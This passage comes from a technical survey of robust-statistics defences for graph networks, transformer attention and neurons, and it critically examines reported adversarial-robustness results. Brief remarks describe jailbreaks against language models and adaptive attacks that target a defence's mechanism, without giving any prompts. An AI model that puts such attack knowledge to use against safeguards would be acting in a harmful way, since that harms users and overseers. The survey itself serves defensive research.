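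GNNGuard, which deletes links between dissimilar nodes by a fixed rule, did far better, with 5.46% and 17.61%. Yet under the direct attacks of Hou and colleagues on Cora ML, its accuracy fell to 44.0% at a budget of 20% and 2.0% at 200%. The results probably conflict because Ngo and colleagues mostly computed their attacks on a fixed substitute model and deliberately left out attacks tailored to a defence's mechanism. Their benchmark is independent evidence that RUNG withstands attacks by someone who doesn't know about it, but it can't confirm the stronger claim that RUNG withstands adaptive attacks.

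Ngo and colleagues draw conflicting conclusions about RUNG on two heterophilic graphs, Squirrel and Chameleon, which are networks of linked Wikipedia pages. Changing one link after training caused errors on only 1.65% of RUNG's targets on Squirrel and 1.27% on Chameleon. When RUNG trained on the altered graph, the rates were 13.63% and 12.32%. In their main discussion, they call RUNG the best defence on these graphs. In the appendix, they conclude from the same low error rates that RUNG becomes unstable there, apparently because they read a lower attack success rate as worse performance.

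The low rates favour RUNG, but they don't show that it uses such graphs well. The measure counts only nodes that the model classified correctly beforehand, so it doesn't reflect any loss of clean accuracy. A network that discards every link would score zero, and GNNGuard did that on Chameleon. RUNG's rates are slightly above zero, so it presumably kept some links. Testing whether the discarded links were useful would require comparing RUNG's clean accuracy with that of an MLP and of a network designed for heterophilic graphs.

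More recent designs try not to assume that dissimilar neighbours are harmful. *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) warns that removing suspicious links can damage structure that the network needs, and prunes links according to how well each one withstands perturbation. *GJDNet* (2026) reports higher accuracy than all its baselines on heterophilic graphs under a global attack on up to 25% of the links. It also led on Cora, Citeseer and a graph of Amazon products, but on PubMed an older method based on feature similarity overtook it once the attack budget reached 10% of the links.

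## Robust attention in transformers

In a graph, the links determine which nodes enter an average. A transformer has no links, so it computes for every pair of tokens how much one contributes to the other. An attention layer first uses learned matrices to turn each token's description into three vectors: a query $\mathbf q_i$, a key $\mathbf k_i$ and a value $\mathbf v_i$. Its output for token $i$ is

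$$\mathbf h_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,\mathbf v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{\mathbf q_i\cdot\mathbf k_j/\sqrt D}}{\sum_m e^{\mathbf q_i\cdot\mathbf k_m/\sqrt D}},$$

where $D$ is the number of coordinates in a key. The weights $a_{ij}$, known as softmax weights, are largest for tokens whose keys point in the same direction as the query. Vision transformers (ViTs) work the same way on images, with small square patches as tokens.

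A corrupted token can do damage if its value lies far from the other values or if its key attracts more attention weight than the original token had.

### Attention as a kernel estimate

Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation*, treat attention as a regression in which the keys are inputs and the values are noisy responses. The layer's task is to predict the value that goes with a new input, the query. The Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a standard method for regression without a fixed formula, averages the responses and gives more weight to nearby inputs:

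$$\hat f(\mathbf q)=\frac{\sum_j\mathbf v_j\,\kappa(\mathbf q,\mathbf k_j)}{\sum_j\kappa(\mathbf q,\mathbf k_j)},\qquad \kappa(\mathbf x,\mathbf x')=e^{-\lVert\mathbf x-\mathbf x'\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)} .$$

Since $\lVert\mathbf q-\mathbf k_j\rVert^2=\lVert\mathbf q\rVert^2+\lVert\mathbf k_j\rVert^2-2\,\mathbf q\cdot\mathbf k_j$, each kernel value $\kappa$ is a product of three factors. The factor with $\lVert\mathbf q\rVert$ cancels between numerator and denominator, and the factor with $\lVert\mathbf k_j\rVert$ also cancels if all keys have the same norm. With $\sigma^2=\sqrt D$, what remains is softmax attention.

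The estimator rests on two density estimates, one for the keys alone and one for keys and values together. A kernel density estimate places a Gaussian bump on every token and averages the bumps. Like any other average, it solves a least-squares problem, although the objects it averages are functions:

$$\hat p=\arg\min_p\ \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\big\lVert\kappa(\mathbf x_j,\cdot)-p\big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $\mathbf x_j$ is either a key or a key joined to its value. Han and colleagues replace the square with Huber's penalty or with a redescending one due to Hampel. IRLS then gives each token a weight $\omega_j$ that falls as its bump gets further from the weighted average of all the bumps. The layer can calculate that distance from kernel values between pairs of tokens:

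$$\big\lVert\kappa(\mathbf x_j,\cdot)-\hat p\big\rVert^2=\kappa(\mathbf x_j,\mathbf x_j)-2\sum_m\omega_m\kappa(\mathbf x_m,\mathbf x_j)+\sum_{m,n}\omega_m\omega_n\kappa(\mathbf x_m,\mathbf x_n).$$

The robust output uses the weights from both densities:

$$\hat{\mathbf h}_i=\frac{\sum_j\mathbf v_j\,\omega_j^{\text{joint}}\,\kappa(\mathbf q_i,\mathbf k_j)}{\sum_j\omega_j^{\text{marginal}}\,\kappa(\mathbf q_i,\mathbf k_j)} .$$

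Han and colleagues call this method RKDE and run only one reweighting step. In one of their image tests, running five steps with the Huber penalty raised accuracy only from 44.15% to 44.18%.

With Huber's penalty, the layer can reduce an outlier's weight only by a limited factor, because every Gaussian bump has the same size, $\kappa(\mathbf x,\mathbf x)=1$, and the distance in the formula never exceeds $\sqrt2$. The paper motivates the method with tokens whose bumps are much larger than the rest, which cannot occur with this kernel. At the Huber threshold of 0.2 used for images, even the most isolated token keeps at least $0.2/\sqrt2\approx14\%$ of the weight of a fully trusted one. The token's value enters the numerator without any limit, so a single extreme value could move the output arbitrarily far, and the breakdown point is still $1/N$. In practice, transformers rescale each token's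 description between layers, which keeps the values within a moderate range. Hampel's penalty, unlike Huber's, can reduce a weight to zero.

A variant called SPKDE sets the weights by multiplying the ordinary density by a factor $\beta>1$ and then finding the closest weighted density whose weights are non-negative and sum to one. Suppose three tokens are nearly identical and a fourth is far from them. The two groups start with 75% and 25% of the weight, and $\beta=1.4$ raises these to 105% and 35%. The closest valid solution takes 20 percentage points from each group, which leaves the isolated token with 15%. At $\beta=2$ it would get no weight. Sparse regions thus lose a larger share of their weight than dense ones, but the layer has to solve a quadratic optimisation problem to find the weights.

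### Median of means over tokens

The median-of-means (MoM) version selects tokens instead of reweighting them. For each query, it draws several blocks of tokens, averages the kernel values $\kappa(\mathbf q,\mathbf k_j)$ within each block, and finds the block with the median average. The layer then computes ordinary attention on that block only. DeepMoM applies the same idea to training examples.

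Classical median of means uses separate blocks, so one outlier can spoil only one of them. Han and colleagues let the blocks overlap because small separate blocks would show the model too little of the text. In their language experiments, each block was 80% as long as the sequence. A single corrupted token therefore contaminates most blocks on average, about 80% of them, or about 55% if a block can draw the same token twice.

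The paper's robustness theorem therefore doesn't apply to this setting. It assumes that the blocks don't overlap and that there are more than twice as many blocks as outliers, and it concerns the estimated density of the keys, not the attention output. Any benefit of overlapping blocks needs another explanation. Perhaps a model that trains on random parts of its context learns to depend less on any single word.

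### Language and image results

Han and colleagues trained language models from scratch on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with 103 million tokens. They tested each model with the same form of attention it was trained with. The table gives test perplexity for the smaller of their two model sizes. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The word-swap test replaces selected keywords with a generic token, "AAA". FourierFormer is an existing transformer with a different kernel.

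| Attention | Clean text | Word swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.3 | 74.6 |
| RKDE, Huber | 32.3 | 55.7 |
| SPKDE | 32.2 | 55.0 |
| MoM | 34.7 | 52.1 |
| FourierFormer | 32.9 | 68.3 |
| FourierFormer with MoM | 33.1 | 51.0 |

All the robust versions reduce the damage considerably. MoM does slightly worse on clean text because it ignores part of every sequence, while reweighting improves the clean result. The perplexity figures for attacked text are approximate. The standard model's reported loss of 4.53 corresponds to a perplexity of about 93 instead of 74.6, although both measures give the same ranking in the table. Replacing keywords with a fixed nonsense token is a crude attack. An adaptive attacker would look for replacements whose keys and values resemble those of the surrounding words.

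Han and colleagues tested a small ViT with 5.7 million parameters on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used dense perturbations, in which every pixel could change by at most 1/255 of its range. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) attacks with a single step along the gradient, while PGD took 20 steps. SPSA needs no gradients because it estimates the direction from the network's outputs at nearby points. DeiT and RVT are stronger versions of the ViT that don't use robust estimators.

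| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 72.2% | 52.6% | 41.8% | 48.3% | not reported |
| DeiT | 74.3% | 53.2% | 41.7% | 49.6% | 0.35 |
| RVT | 74.4% | 53.7% | 43.4% | 51.4% | 0.41 |
| ViT with RKDE, Huber | 72.8% | 55.8% | 44.2% | 52.4% | 0.43 |
| ViT with SPKDE | 73.2% | 56.0% | 44.5% | 52.6% | 1.45 |
| ViT with MoM | 71.9% | 55.8% | 43.8% | 49.4% | 0.37 |

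The best robust version is 2.7 points more accurate than the plain ViT under PGD and 4.3 points more accurate under SPSA, but only about one point more accurate than RVT under either attack. Gradient masking probably doesn't explain the improvement, since it persists under SPSA, which doesn't use the network's gradients, and PGD lowers every network's accuracy more than SPSA does. The improvement is real but small, as one might expect from an estimator designed for contamination. The attacks were also weak, leaving every network with more than 41% accuracy.

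The same networks did better on some unusual images. SPKDE raised the ViT's accuracy from 0.2% to 8.3% on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong. But RVT reached 9.5% without a robust estimator.

RKDE with one step takes about 23% longer per iteration than DeiT, MoM takes about 6% longer, and SPKDE takes four times as long. Longer sequences would slow RKDE further, because the computation for some of its operations grows with the cube of the number of tokens, rather than the square as in ordinary attention.

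### Changing the penalty in a trained transformer

A robust layer is easier to adopt if it works in a network that somebody has already trained. That is the aim of Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, by the same research group as RUNG. They leave the softmax weights alone and change only how the layer combines the values. For one output token with weights $a_j$, the layer minimises

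$$\mathcal L(\mathbf z)=\sum_{j=1}^N a_j\,\rho\big(\lVert\mathbf v_j-\mathbf z\rVert\big),$$

which gives ordinary attention when $\rho$ is the square.

Let $r_j$ be the distance from $\mathbf v_j$ to the current estimate $\mathbf z^{(k)}$, and let $w(r)=\rho'(r)/r$. As in RUNG, the tangents of a penalty that is concave in the squared distance give a quadratic upper bound on $\mathcal L$. The gradient of that bound is zero where $\sum_j a_jw(r_j)(\mathbf z-\mathbf v_j)=0$, and solving for $\mathbf z$ gives the update

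$$\mathbf z^{(k+1)}=\frac{\sum_j a_j\,w(r_j)\,\mathbf v_j}{\sum_j a_j\,w(r_j)} .$$

This is the IRLS step for attention. Hou and colleagues call it Newton-IRLS because a Newton step reaches the minimum of a quadratic immediately. They claim that the algorithm inherits the quadratic convergence of Newton's method, but their argument doesn't establish this, because the quadratic bound changes at every step. What they do prove is that $\mathcal L$ never rises. (The lemma asks for a "non-convex" function where the proof needs a concave one.)

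With the MCP penalty from RUNG, the layer starts from the ordinary attention output and repeats four operations, each of which takes one line of code:

1. Compute the distance $D_{ij}$ from every current output $\mathbf z_i$ to every value $\mathbf v_j$.
2. Compute the robust factors $W_{ij}=\max(1/D_{ij}-1/\gamma,\,0)$.
3. Multiply each factor by the attention weight $a_{ij}$ and rescale each row to sum to one.
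4. Replace each $\mathbf z_i$ with the average of the values under the new weights.

By default, Hou and colleagues use three repetitions and a threshold of $\gamma=4$.

### One step with four tokens

If four tokens have the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, and each has an attention weight of 0.25, ordinary attention returns 4, which is larger than any of the clean values 1, 2 and 3. The table shows the first robust step from 4 with $\gamma=4$.

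| Value | Distance from 4 | Robust factor | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | $1/3-1/4=0.083$ | 7.7% |
| 2 | 2 | $1/2-1/4=0.25$ | 23.1% |
| 3 | 1 | $1-1/4=0.75$ | 69.2% |
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 0% |

The new output is $0.077\times1+0.231\times2+0.692\times3\approx2.62$. The outlier no longer contributes directly, but it has shifted the starting point towards 3, so 3 gets too much weight. Two more steps give 2.48 and 2.32, and the outputs approach 2.

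The limit equals the clean mean here only because the clean values are symmetric. In general, the MCP behaves like the absolute value near zero, so the layer returns something close to a median of the nearby values. For the clean values 1, 2 and 6 with equal attention weights, the ordinary output is 3, but the robust output tends to 2. The layer therefore changes the network's calculations even when nobody has attacked it, and later layers receive inputs they were not trained on.

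A small threshold can also stop the layer from passing on any information about the values. If all the values lie further than $\gamma$ from the starting average, every robust factor is zero, and the rescaling function in the published code returns a vector of zeros.

### Text classifiers without retraining

The main experiments use BERT, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters, to sort news articles from the AGNEWS collection into four topics. The TextFooler attack finds the words that matter most for the prediction and replaces them with close synonyms until the prediction changes. The other attacks misspell words or choose synonyms by different rules. In the table, adversarial training means that Hou and colleagues added 1,000 examples before every pass through the data, generated by the same attack used in the test. FreeLB is a form of adversarial training that perturbs the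 numerical representations of words.

| Model | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.2% | 19.7% | 31.7% | 37.5% | 43.1% |
| BERT, FreeLB | 94.2% | 38.0% | 42.8% | 56.1% | 57.0% |
| BERT, adversarial training | 94.1% | 42.1% | 56.1% | 42.4% | 62.6% |
| Robust layer, ℓ1 | 94.2% | 23.8% | 43.8% | 48.7% | 46.5% |
| Robust layer, Huber | 94.2% | 24.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% | 48.4% |
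| Robust layer, MCP | 93.2% | 39.2% | 48.3% | 51.8% | 56.2% |
| MCP layer and adversarial training | 94.0% | 56.8% | 60.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Under the TextFooler attack, the MCP layer doubles BERT's accuracy without retraining, adding 19.5 points. Adversarial training, which uses examples of the attack, adds 22.4 points, and the two methods together add 37.1.

TextFooler queries the defended model and needs no gradients, so gradient masking cannot explain this result. But the attack does not exploit the defence's structure, because it picks synonyms for their effect on the prediction without constraining their values to stay close to the consensus.

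The gain varies considerably. The MCP layer raised accuracy under TextFooler from 20.6% to 48.9% for ALBERT, a compressed relative of BERT, but only from 13.0% to 24.4% for RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved training. On IMDB film reviews, the layer raised BERT's accuracy from 11.8% to 22.1%, while adversarial training reached 33.6%.

In other experiments in the paper, the MCP layer helped more when the attacker could change more words. With at most 10% of the words changed, ALBERT's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 64.7%, and the layer recovered 2.9 points. With a limit of 40%, it recovered 23.2 points. These results don't quite fit the idea that the layer works by keeping a few outliers from distorting a clean majority, because then the benefit should be clearest when few words are changed.

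Hou and colleagues also measured how far the perturbed words' values lay from the clean attention output, again on IMDB. The average squared distance was between 6.2 and 8.1 in each of BERT's twelve attention modules, or distances of 2.5 to 2.8. A threshold of 4 therefore reduces a typical perturbed word's weight without removing the word. At a distance of 2.7, the MCP's robust factor is 0.12, compared with 0.25 at a distance of 2. The ℓ1 penalty separates these two cases less, with factors of 0.37 and 0.50. This may explain why the MCP does better on AGNEWS even when it discards few tokens.

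Three robust steps increased processing time by a factor of 2.3, from 6.14 to 14.34 milliseconds, and gave an accuracy of 37.8%. The headline accuracy of 39.2% required five steps, which took 19.89 milliseconds. Three steps therefore provide most of the benefit in less time.

### Larger language models

An attacker may alter the instruction given to a language model instead of the text it refers to. Hou and colleagues tested this on the 770-million-parameter T5 model, using sentences from film reviews. Changing 12 words of the instruction reduced accuracy from 89.1% to 29.7% for the ordinary model and from 87.1% to 61.4% for the model with the MCP layer. The reported accuracies are consistent with a test set of about 100 sentences, so differences of a few points mean little, but the two models differed by about 32 points under attack.

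The MCP did not transfer well to LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters, because it cost too much clean accuracy. So did the ℓ1 penalty. Both give different weights to nearby values that ordinary attention would treat equally. Hou and colleagues therefore combined the MCP with Huber's penalty. The result is quadratic up to a threshold $\delta$ and constant beyond $\gamma$:

$$w(r)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } r<\delta,\\[1mm] \dfrac{\delta}{\gamma-\delta}\Big(\dfrac{\gamma}{r}-1\Big) & \text{if } \delta\le r<\gamma,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } r\ge\gamma .\end{cases}$$

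If all the values lie within $\delta$ of the ordinary output, the layer reproduces ordinary attention exactly. In the earlier example of 1, 2 and 6, any $\delta$ above 3 would leave the output at 3. Hou and colleagues recommend this penalty or Huber's for models of LLaMA's size. A Huber layer strongly reduced the success of jailbreaks (attacks that try to make a chatbot produce harmful content) prepared on the unprotected model, but it helped much less when the attacker targeted the protected model.

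These language models date from 2023 or earlier and are small by current standards. The penalty had to be gentler at 7 billion parameters, which suggests that results from BERT do not transfer well to larger models.

### The vision result and its missing checks

The paper's most striking result is for a ViT on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. A PGD attack with a perturbation of up to 8/255 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0.26%. With the MCP layer and no adversarial training, the reported accuracy was 33.40% under attack and 98.40% on clean images.

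No single version of the network achieved both numbers. The detailed results show what happened as Hou and colleagues varied the number of steps and the threshold:

| Robust steps | $\gamma$ | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | FGSM, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.7% | 0.3% | 35.1% |
| 3 | 2 | 98.4% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| 3 | 4 | 95.8% | 6.5% | 47.4% |
| 4 | 4 | 94.3% | 14.6% | 49.3% |
| 5 | 4 | 93.4% | 23.3% | 49.4% |
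| 6 | 4 | 92.6% | 28.9% | 48.2% |
| 8 | 4 | 91.4% | 33.4% | not reported |

The network with 98.4% clean accuracy had only 3.0% accuracy under attack, and the one that reached 33.4% under attack had lost more than seven points of clean accuracy. The second network also needed eight robust steps, so by the paper's count its attention calculation takes about 8.5 times as many operations as usual. The paper also combines results from different settings in a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Its main table pairs a clean accuracy of 63.3% with 28.2% under TextFooler, but the setting that reached 28.2% had a clean accuracy of 56.0%, not far above guessing between two answers.

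The improvement with more steps is also puzzling. Hou and colleagues report that their algorithm gets close to its solution within three steps. Further steps should then change the output little, yet accuracy under PGD rises fivefold between three and eight steps. Accuracy under FGSM barely changes from three steps to six, the range where both attacks were run.

Gradient masking could produce this pattern. PGD is normally much stronger than FGSM because it recomputes the gradient after every small change. If each additional robust step makes the gradients less reliable, PGD loses that advantage while the network's real weaknesses remain. The MCP layer could cause this because its factors have zero gradient beyond $\gamma$ and change very rapidly near a token. The evidence is only suggestive. PGD still does more damage than FGSM in every row where both were run, so its gradients are still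 somewhat useful.

More demanding attacks could settle the question, but on images the study used only FGSM and seven-step PGD. A stronger standard test is AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that searches for the nearest class boundary, and Square, which needs no gradients. An adaptive test would also replace the MCP with a smooth substitute while searching for adversarial inputs, as in the attacks on graph defences. Until someone runs such tests, 33.4% is best read as an upper limit on the network's accuracy at this perturbation size.

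Caution is also warranted because the perturbation is dense, and robust statistics gives no reason to expect a redescending estimator to withstand it. Han and colleagues, who did include a gradient-free attack, found gains of only a few points, though they used a perturbation size of 1/255 and a different network. Hou and colleagues report a rise from 30.2% to 65.6% on ImageNet at the same perturbation size.

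The layer's result on graphs fits the theory better, because false links are a form of contamination. In a graph attention network, which computes attention weights between linked nodes, the MCP layer raised accuracy on Cora ML from 56.7% to 66.5% when an adaptive attack changed 40% of the links. RUNG reached 65.1% with the same share of links changed.

### Breakdown depends on attention mass

ProTransformer makes the average of the values robust, but the weights $a_j$ still come from queries and keys that the attacker may have influenced. In an ordinary sample every value has the same weight, so the breakdown point depends on the number of bad values. In attention the weights differ, so the breakdown point depends on the bad values' share of the total weight, or attention mass.

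With the ℓ1 penalty, a single token that holds more than half of the attention weight determines the output completely. Suppose token $m$ has weight $a_m>\tfrac12$ and value $\mathbf v_m$. Moving the output a distance $t>0$ away from $\mathbf v_m$ adds $a_mt$ to the objective. By the triangle inequality, the move brings the output closer to each of the other values by at most $t$, so it reduces the other terms by at most $(1-a_m)t$ in total, which is less than $a_mt$. The minimum is therefore at $\mathbf v_m$, regardless of how many clean tokens there are or how closely they agree.

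Softmax can give a single token such a majority. In a sequence of 100 tokens, if 99 have the same score $\mathbf q\cdot\mathbf k_j/\sqrt D$, the remaining one gets half of the mass if its score is only $\ln 99\approx4.6$ higher.

The MCP doesn't remove this weakness and can give a worse result than ordinary attention. In the four-token example, if the value 10 has a weight of 0.7 and the three clean values have weights of 0.1 each, ordinary attention returns 7.6. The clean values are all more than 4 away from this average, so the first MCP step discards them and returns 10.

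How often an attacker can gain that much attention depends on the attack. Replacing a word with a close synonym probably changes its key only moderately, but an attacker who can append arbitrary text has far more freedom to find tokens with keys that attract it. Once the first attention layer has spread the change to the clean words, a robust average of the values can do little to remove it.

RKDE offers some protection against manipulated keys, because it gives less weight to tokens whose keys are isolated from the rest. But a key can attract a lot of attention without being isolated. It only has to be close to the query, and the attacker can place several similar tokens there so that none of their keys is isolated.

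### Later designs

More recent work focuses more on the attention weights themselves. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the success of one common family of jailbreaks to attention's sensitivity to small changes in queries, keys and values. The remedies it discusses include a training penalty for low entropy, which discourages the model from concentrating attention on a few tokens, and clipping, which caps the weights directly. Both address the majority problem. If no token can hold more than 10% of the attention, an attacker needs at least six tokens to outweigh the rest. The drawback is that both methods hinder attention heads that should concentrate on one token, for example when a pronoun refers to a particular name.

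*QUEST* (2026) also changes how the layer computes its weights. Its query-modulated spherical attention puts the keys on a sphere, so they all have the same length and a token can't attract attention simply by having a long key. The paper reports that QUEST focuses more evenly on the relevant parts of an object, while standard attention concentrates on a few of them. In tests on a small ViT, QUEST was more robust than standard attention under every attack, including SPSA and AutoAttack, which were missing from ProTransformer's image experiments. Combining QUEST with Elliptical attention, an earlier modification of the weights, also improved both robustness and clean accuracy. The SPSA and AutoAttack tests make the evidence for QUEST's robustness to dense perturbations more reliable than the evidence for ProTransformer's, even though QUEST doesn't use a robust estimator for the values.

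The theoretical paper *The Transformer as a Polar State Estimator* (2026) questions whether softmax attention is a non-robust estimator. It treats each token as a noisy reading of a direction $\mathbf u$ and measures disagreement by $d_j^2=2\kappa_j(1-\mathbf u\cdot\hat{\mathbf u}_j)$, where $\hat{\mathbf u}_j$ is the direction that token $j$ indicates and $\kappa_j$ is the precision of the reading. With a squared penalty, one inconsistent token could shift the estimate substantially. A robust penalty gives each token a weight that falls as $d_j^2$ grows. For one classical redescending penalty, this weight is exponential and reproduces softmax attention. The paper's alternative weight, based on Student's t-distribution, falls more slowly and approaches softmax attention as one of its parameters grows.

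This is compatible with ProTransformer, which derives ordinary attention from plain least squares, because the two derivations measure different residuals. In the first, softmax reduces the weight of tokens that disagree with the query. In ProTransformer's derivation, the weights are given, and nothing limits the influence of a token whose value is far from the others. Softmax may therefore be robust to irrelevant tokens but still fragile when an attacker makes a token with a harmful value match the query.

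*Robustness Tokens* (2025) leaves the attention formula unchanged and adds a few learned, secret tokens to the input of a trained ViT. The tokens made several ViTs more robust to attacks prepared without knowledge of them and hardly affected performance on other tasks. The paper acknowledges that training such tokens is quick, so an attacker might train a similar set and use it to prepare a stronger attack.

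The same paper found that attacks exploit massive activations, a few extremely large numbers inside many trained transformers, and that the added tokens learn to restore them. An extreme value can therefore be part of a transformer's normal operation. Massive activations occur in the tokens' descriptions and do not necessarily appear as outliers in a particular attention layer. Where they do, a redescending penalty would discard information the network relies on, which might contribute to the loss of clean accuracy in larger models.

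## Robust neurons and convolutions

An attention layer outputs an average, so a robust estimate can replace that average directly. But an ordinary neuron outputs a weighted sum, as does a convolution, which applies the same neuron to every small patch of an image. In *Robustness Reprogramming for Representation Learning*, Hou, Torkamani and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to both. They want to make a trained network more robust while changing its parameters as little as possible, ideally not at all. The survey *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) describes earlier blocks that clean up an image network's features with mean, median and other filters, whereas the new design puts the median inside the neuron.

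### From a sum to a median

Take a neuron with $D$ inputs $x_d$ and weights $a_d$, and call the products $t_d=a_dx_d$ its terms. Its output $z=\sum_d t_d$ is $D$ times the mean of the terms, so it solves the least-squares problem

$$\min_z\ \sum_{d=1}^{D}\Big(\frac zD-t_d\Big)^2 .$$

With the absolute value in place of the square, the best $z/D$ is the median of the terms, and the output becomes $D$ times that median. IRLS approximates it, starting from the ordinary sum $z^{(0)}=z$:

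$$z^{(k+1)}=D\cdot\frac{\sum_d w_d^{(k)}\,t_d}{\sum_d w_d^{(k)}},\qquad w_d^{(k)}=\frac{1}{\lvert t_d-z^{(k)}/D\rvert} .$$

The published code adds 0.001 to each distance to avoid dividing by zero. After $K$ steps, the layer mixes the result with the original sum:

$$z_{\text{hybrid}}=\lambda z+(1-\lambda)\,z^{(K)} .$$

At $\lambda=1$ this is the original neuron, and at $\lambda=0$ only the robust estimate remains.

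Suppose a neuron has inputs 1, 2, 1, 3 and 2 and weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The weighted terms are 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8. Their sum is 2.6, and five times their median is 2.5. If a fault changes the third input from 1 to 11, its term becomes 5.5. The sum rises to 7.6, while five times the median rises only to 3.0. The table shows the first IRLS step, which starts from the corrupted mean of 1.52.

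| Term | Distance from 1.52 | Weight | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 20.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 24.5% |
| 5.5 | 3.98 | 0.25 | 5.7% |
| 0.3 | 1.22 | 0.82 | 18.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 31.3% |

The new weighted average is 0.844, which gives an output of 4.22. Two more steps give 3.74 and 3.58, so the output converges slowly to 3.0. With one step and $\lambda=0.5$, the hybrid neuron returns 5.91. Even with the exact median it would return 5.3, because half of the corrupted sum remains. Mixing reduces the damage, but for any $\lambda$ above zero a single extreme term can still move the output without limit, so the breakdown point stays at $1/D$ and the neuron loses the guarantee that motivates the median.

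### Three modes on handwritten digits

Hou and colleagues propose three ways to use the hybrid layer. The first, which takes the least compute, keeps the trained weights and sets a single $\lambda$ by hand for all layers. The second also keeps the weights frozen but learns a separate $\lambda$ for each layer in a short round of training. The third, which takes the most compute, trains the weights as well, for five passes through the data in the experiments on small networks. The training that learns $\lambda$ uses images perturbed by the single-step attack FGSM, so it is a light form of adversarial training.

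The main test uses FGSM to attack a three-layer perceptron on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The attack budget is the largest change allowed to any pixel. The rows with a fixed $\lambda$ all use one IRLS step.

| Network | Clean | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8% | 31.8% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, adversarial training | 76.4% | 66.0% | 57.6% | 9.1% |
| Fixed $\lambda=0.9$ | 90.8% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 2.3% |
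| Fixed $\lambda=0.5$ | 84.1% | 74.4% | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Fixed $\lambda=0$ | 18.8% | 17.6% | 16.4% | 9.4% |
| Learned $\lambda$ | 81.5% | 75.3% | 61.2% | 20.1% |
| Everything tuned | 86.1% | 81.7% | 75.8% | 39.8% |

At a budget of 0.1, the fixed setting $\lambda=0.5$ raises accuracy from 2.6% to 50.0% but lowers clean accuracy by 6.7 points. The fully tuned network reaches 75.8%, but the fair comparison is with the adversarially trained network, which reaches 57.6%. That baseline may be weak. Ordinary perceptrons of this kind usually get about 98% of MNIST digits right, so the 90.8% here suggests incomplete training, and the adversarially trained network gets only 76.4% of clean digits right.

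The table's row for the learned version comes from training at a perturbation size of 0.3. When Hou and colleagues trained the three values of $\lambda$ at 0.2 instead, clean accuracy rose to 90.3% and accuracy at a budget of 0.1 rose to 67.5%.

More IRLS steps also help at high values of $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.9$, using four steps instead of one raises accuracy at a budget of 0.1 from 17.9% to 61.1%, and clean accuracy stays at 90.6%. Taken at face value, this is better than any fixed $\lambda$ with one step, and it needs no training.

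The hybrid network's 61.1% accuracy under FGSM computed on the hybrid itself is also hard to explain. At $\lambda=0.9$, nine tenths of every sum is the same as in the ordinary network. A perturbed image that fools the ordinary network moves this part of each sum nearly as far as before, and nothing in the design makes the remaining tenth push back strongly enough to compensate. The perturbations that reduce the ordinary network's accuracy to 2.6% should therefore still fool the hybrid on most images. The most likely reason for the higher accuracy is gradient masking. The IRLS weights change abruptly for terms near the current estimate, so a gradient that passes through several IRLS steps may point in a poor direction, and FGSM takes only one step using that gradient. Running the ordinary network's adversarial images through the hybrid would test this with little compute, but the paper reports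 no such transfer attack.

### Why the full median fails

At $\lambda=0$, the perceptron loses almost everything it learned. A robust estimate of a centre assumes that most of the values are noisy readings of the same quantity, but a neuron's terms are contributions from different inputs, and a few large ones often carry the signal. If a neuron detects a feature through the terms 0, 0, 0, 2 and 3, the sum is 5, but five times the median is 0 because the median discards the 2 and the 3 as outliers.

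MNIST is an extreme case because about four fifths of the pixels in an average image are blank. If blank pixels have the value zero, more than half of the terms in every first-layer neuron are zero, whatever the weights, so an exact median would give the same output for almost every digit. A single IRLS step moves only part of the way to the median, which is presumably why accuracy is 18.8% rather than the 10% expected from guessing.

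The learned values of $\lambda$ support this explanation. In the fully tuned perceptron they are 0.925, 0.119 and 0.325, so the first layer, which takes the pixels as input, stays almost entirely linear, while the middle layer relies mostly on the robust estimate. The first layer also had the highest $\lambda$ in all seven runs in which Hou and colleagues trained only the three $\lambda$ values.

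Symmetric terms would reduce the problem but not remove it. If the terms behave like independent Gaussian draws, the correlation across inputs between their sum and $D$ times their median is only $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$, the square root of the median's efficiency. The difference between the two is typically about three quarters as large as the sum's own variation, so the next layer receives inputs it was not trained on.

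Errors also accumulate with depth, and Hou and colleagues tentatively attribute the loss of clean accuracy to this. In networks with ReLU activations, many terms are exactly zero, so the robust output tends to be smaller than the sum. In a rough model of the extreme case, the robust output is zero and a hybrid layer outputs $\lambda z$. Three such layers at $\lambda=0.5$ shrink the signal to 12.5% of its original size, and eighteen at $\lambda=0.8$ shrink it to 1.8%. Shrinkage alone would not change the ranking of the classes in a network without bias terms, but a trained network's biases and normalisation constants are fitted to the original scale. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, make the real effect milder.

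### Deeper image networks

The experiments on ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network with skip connections, show the same problem. The version in the next table has one eighth of the usual width and classifies the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The attack is PGD, which takes many small steps.

| Network | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
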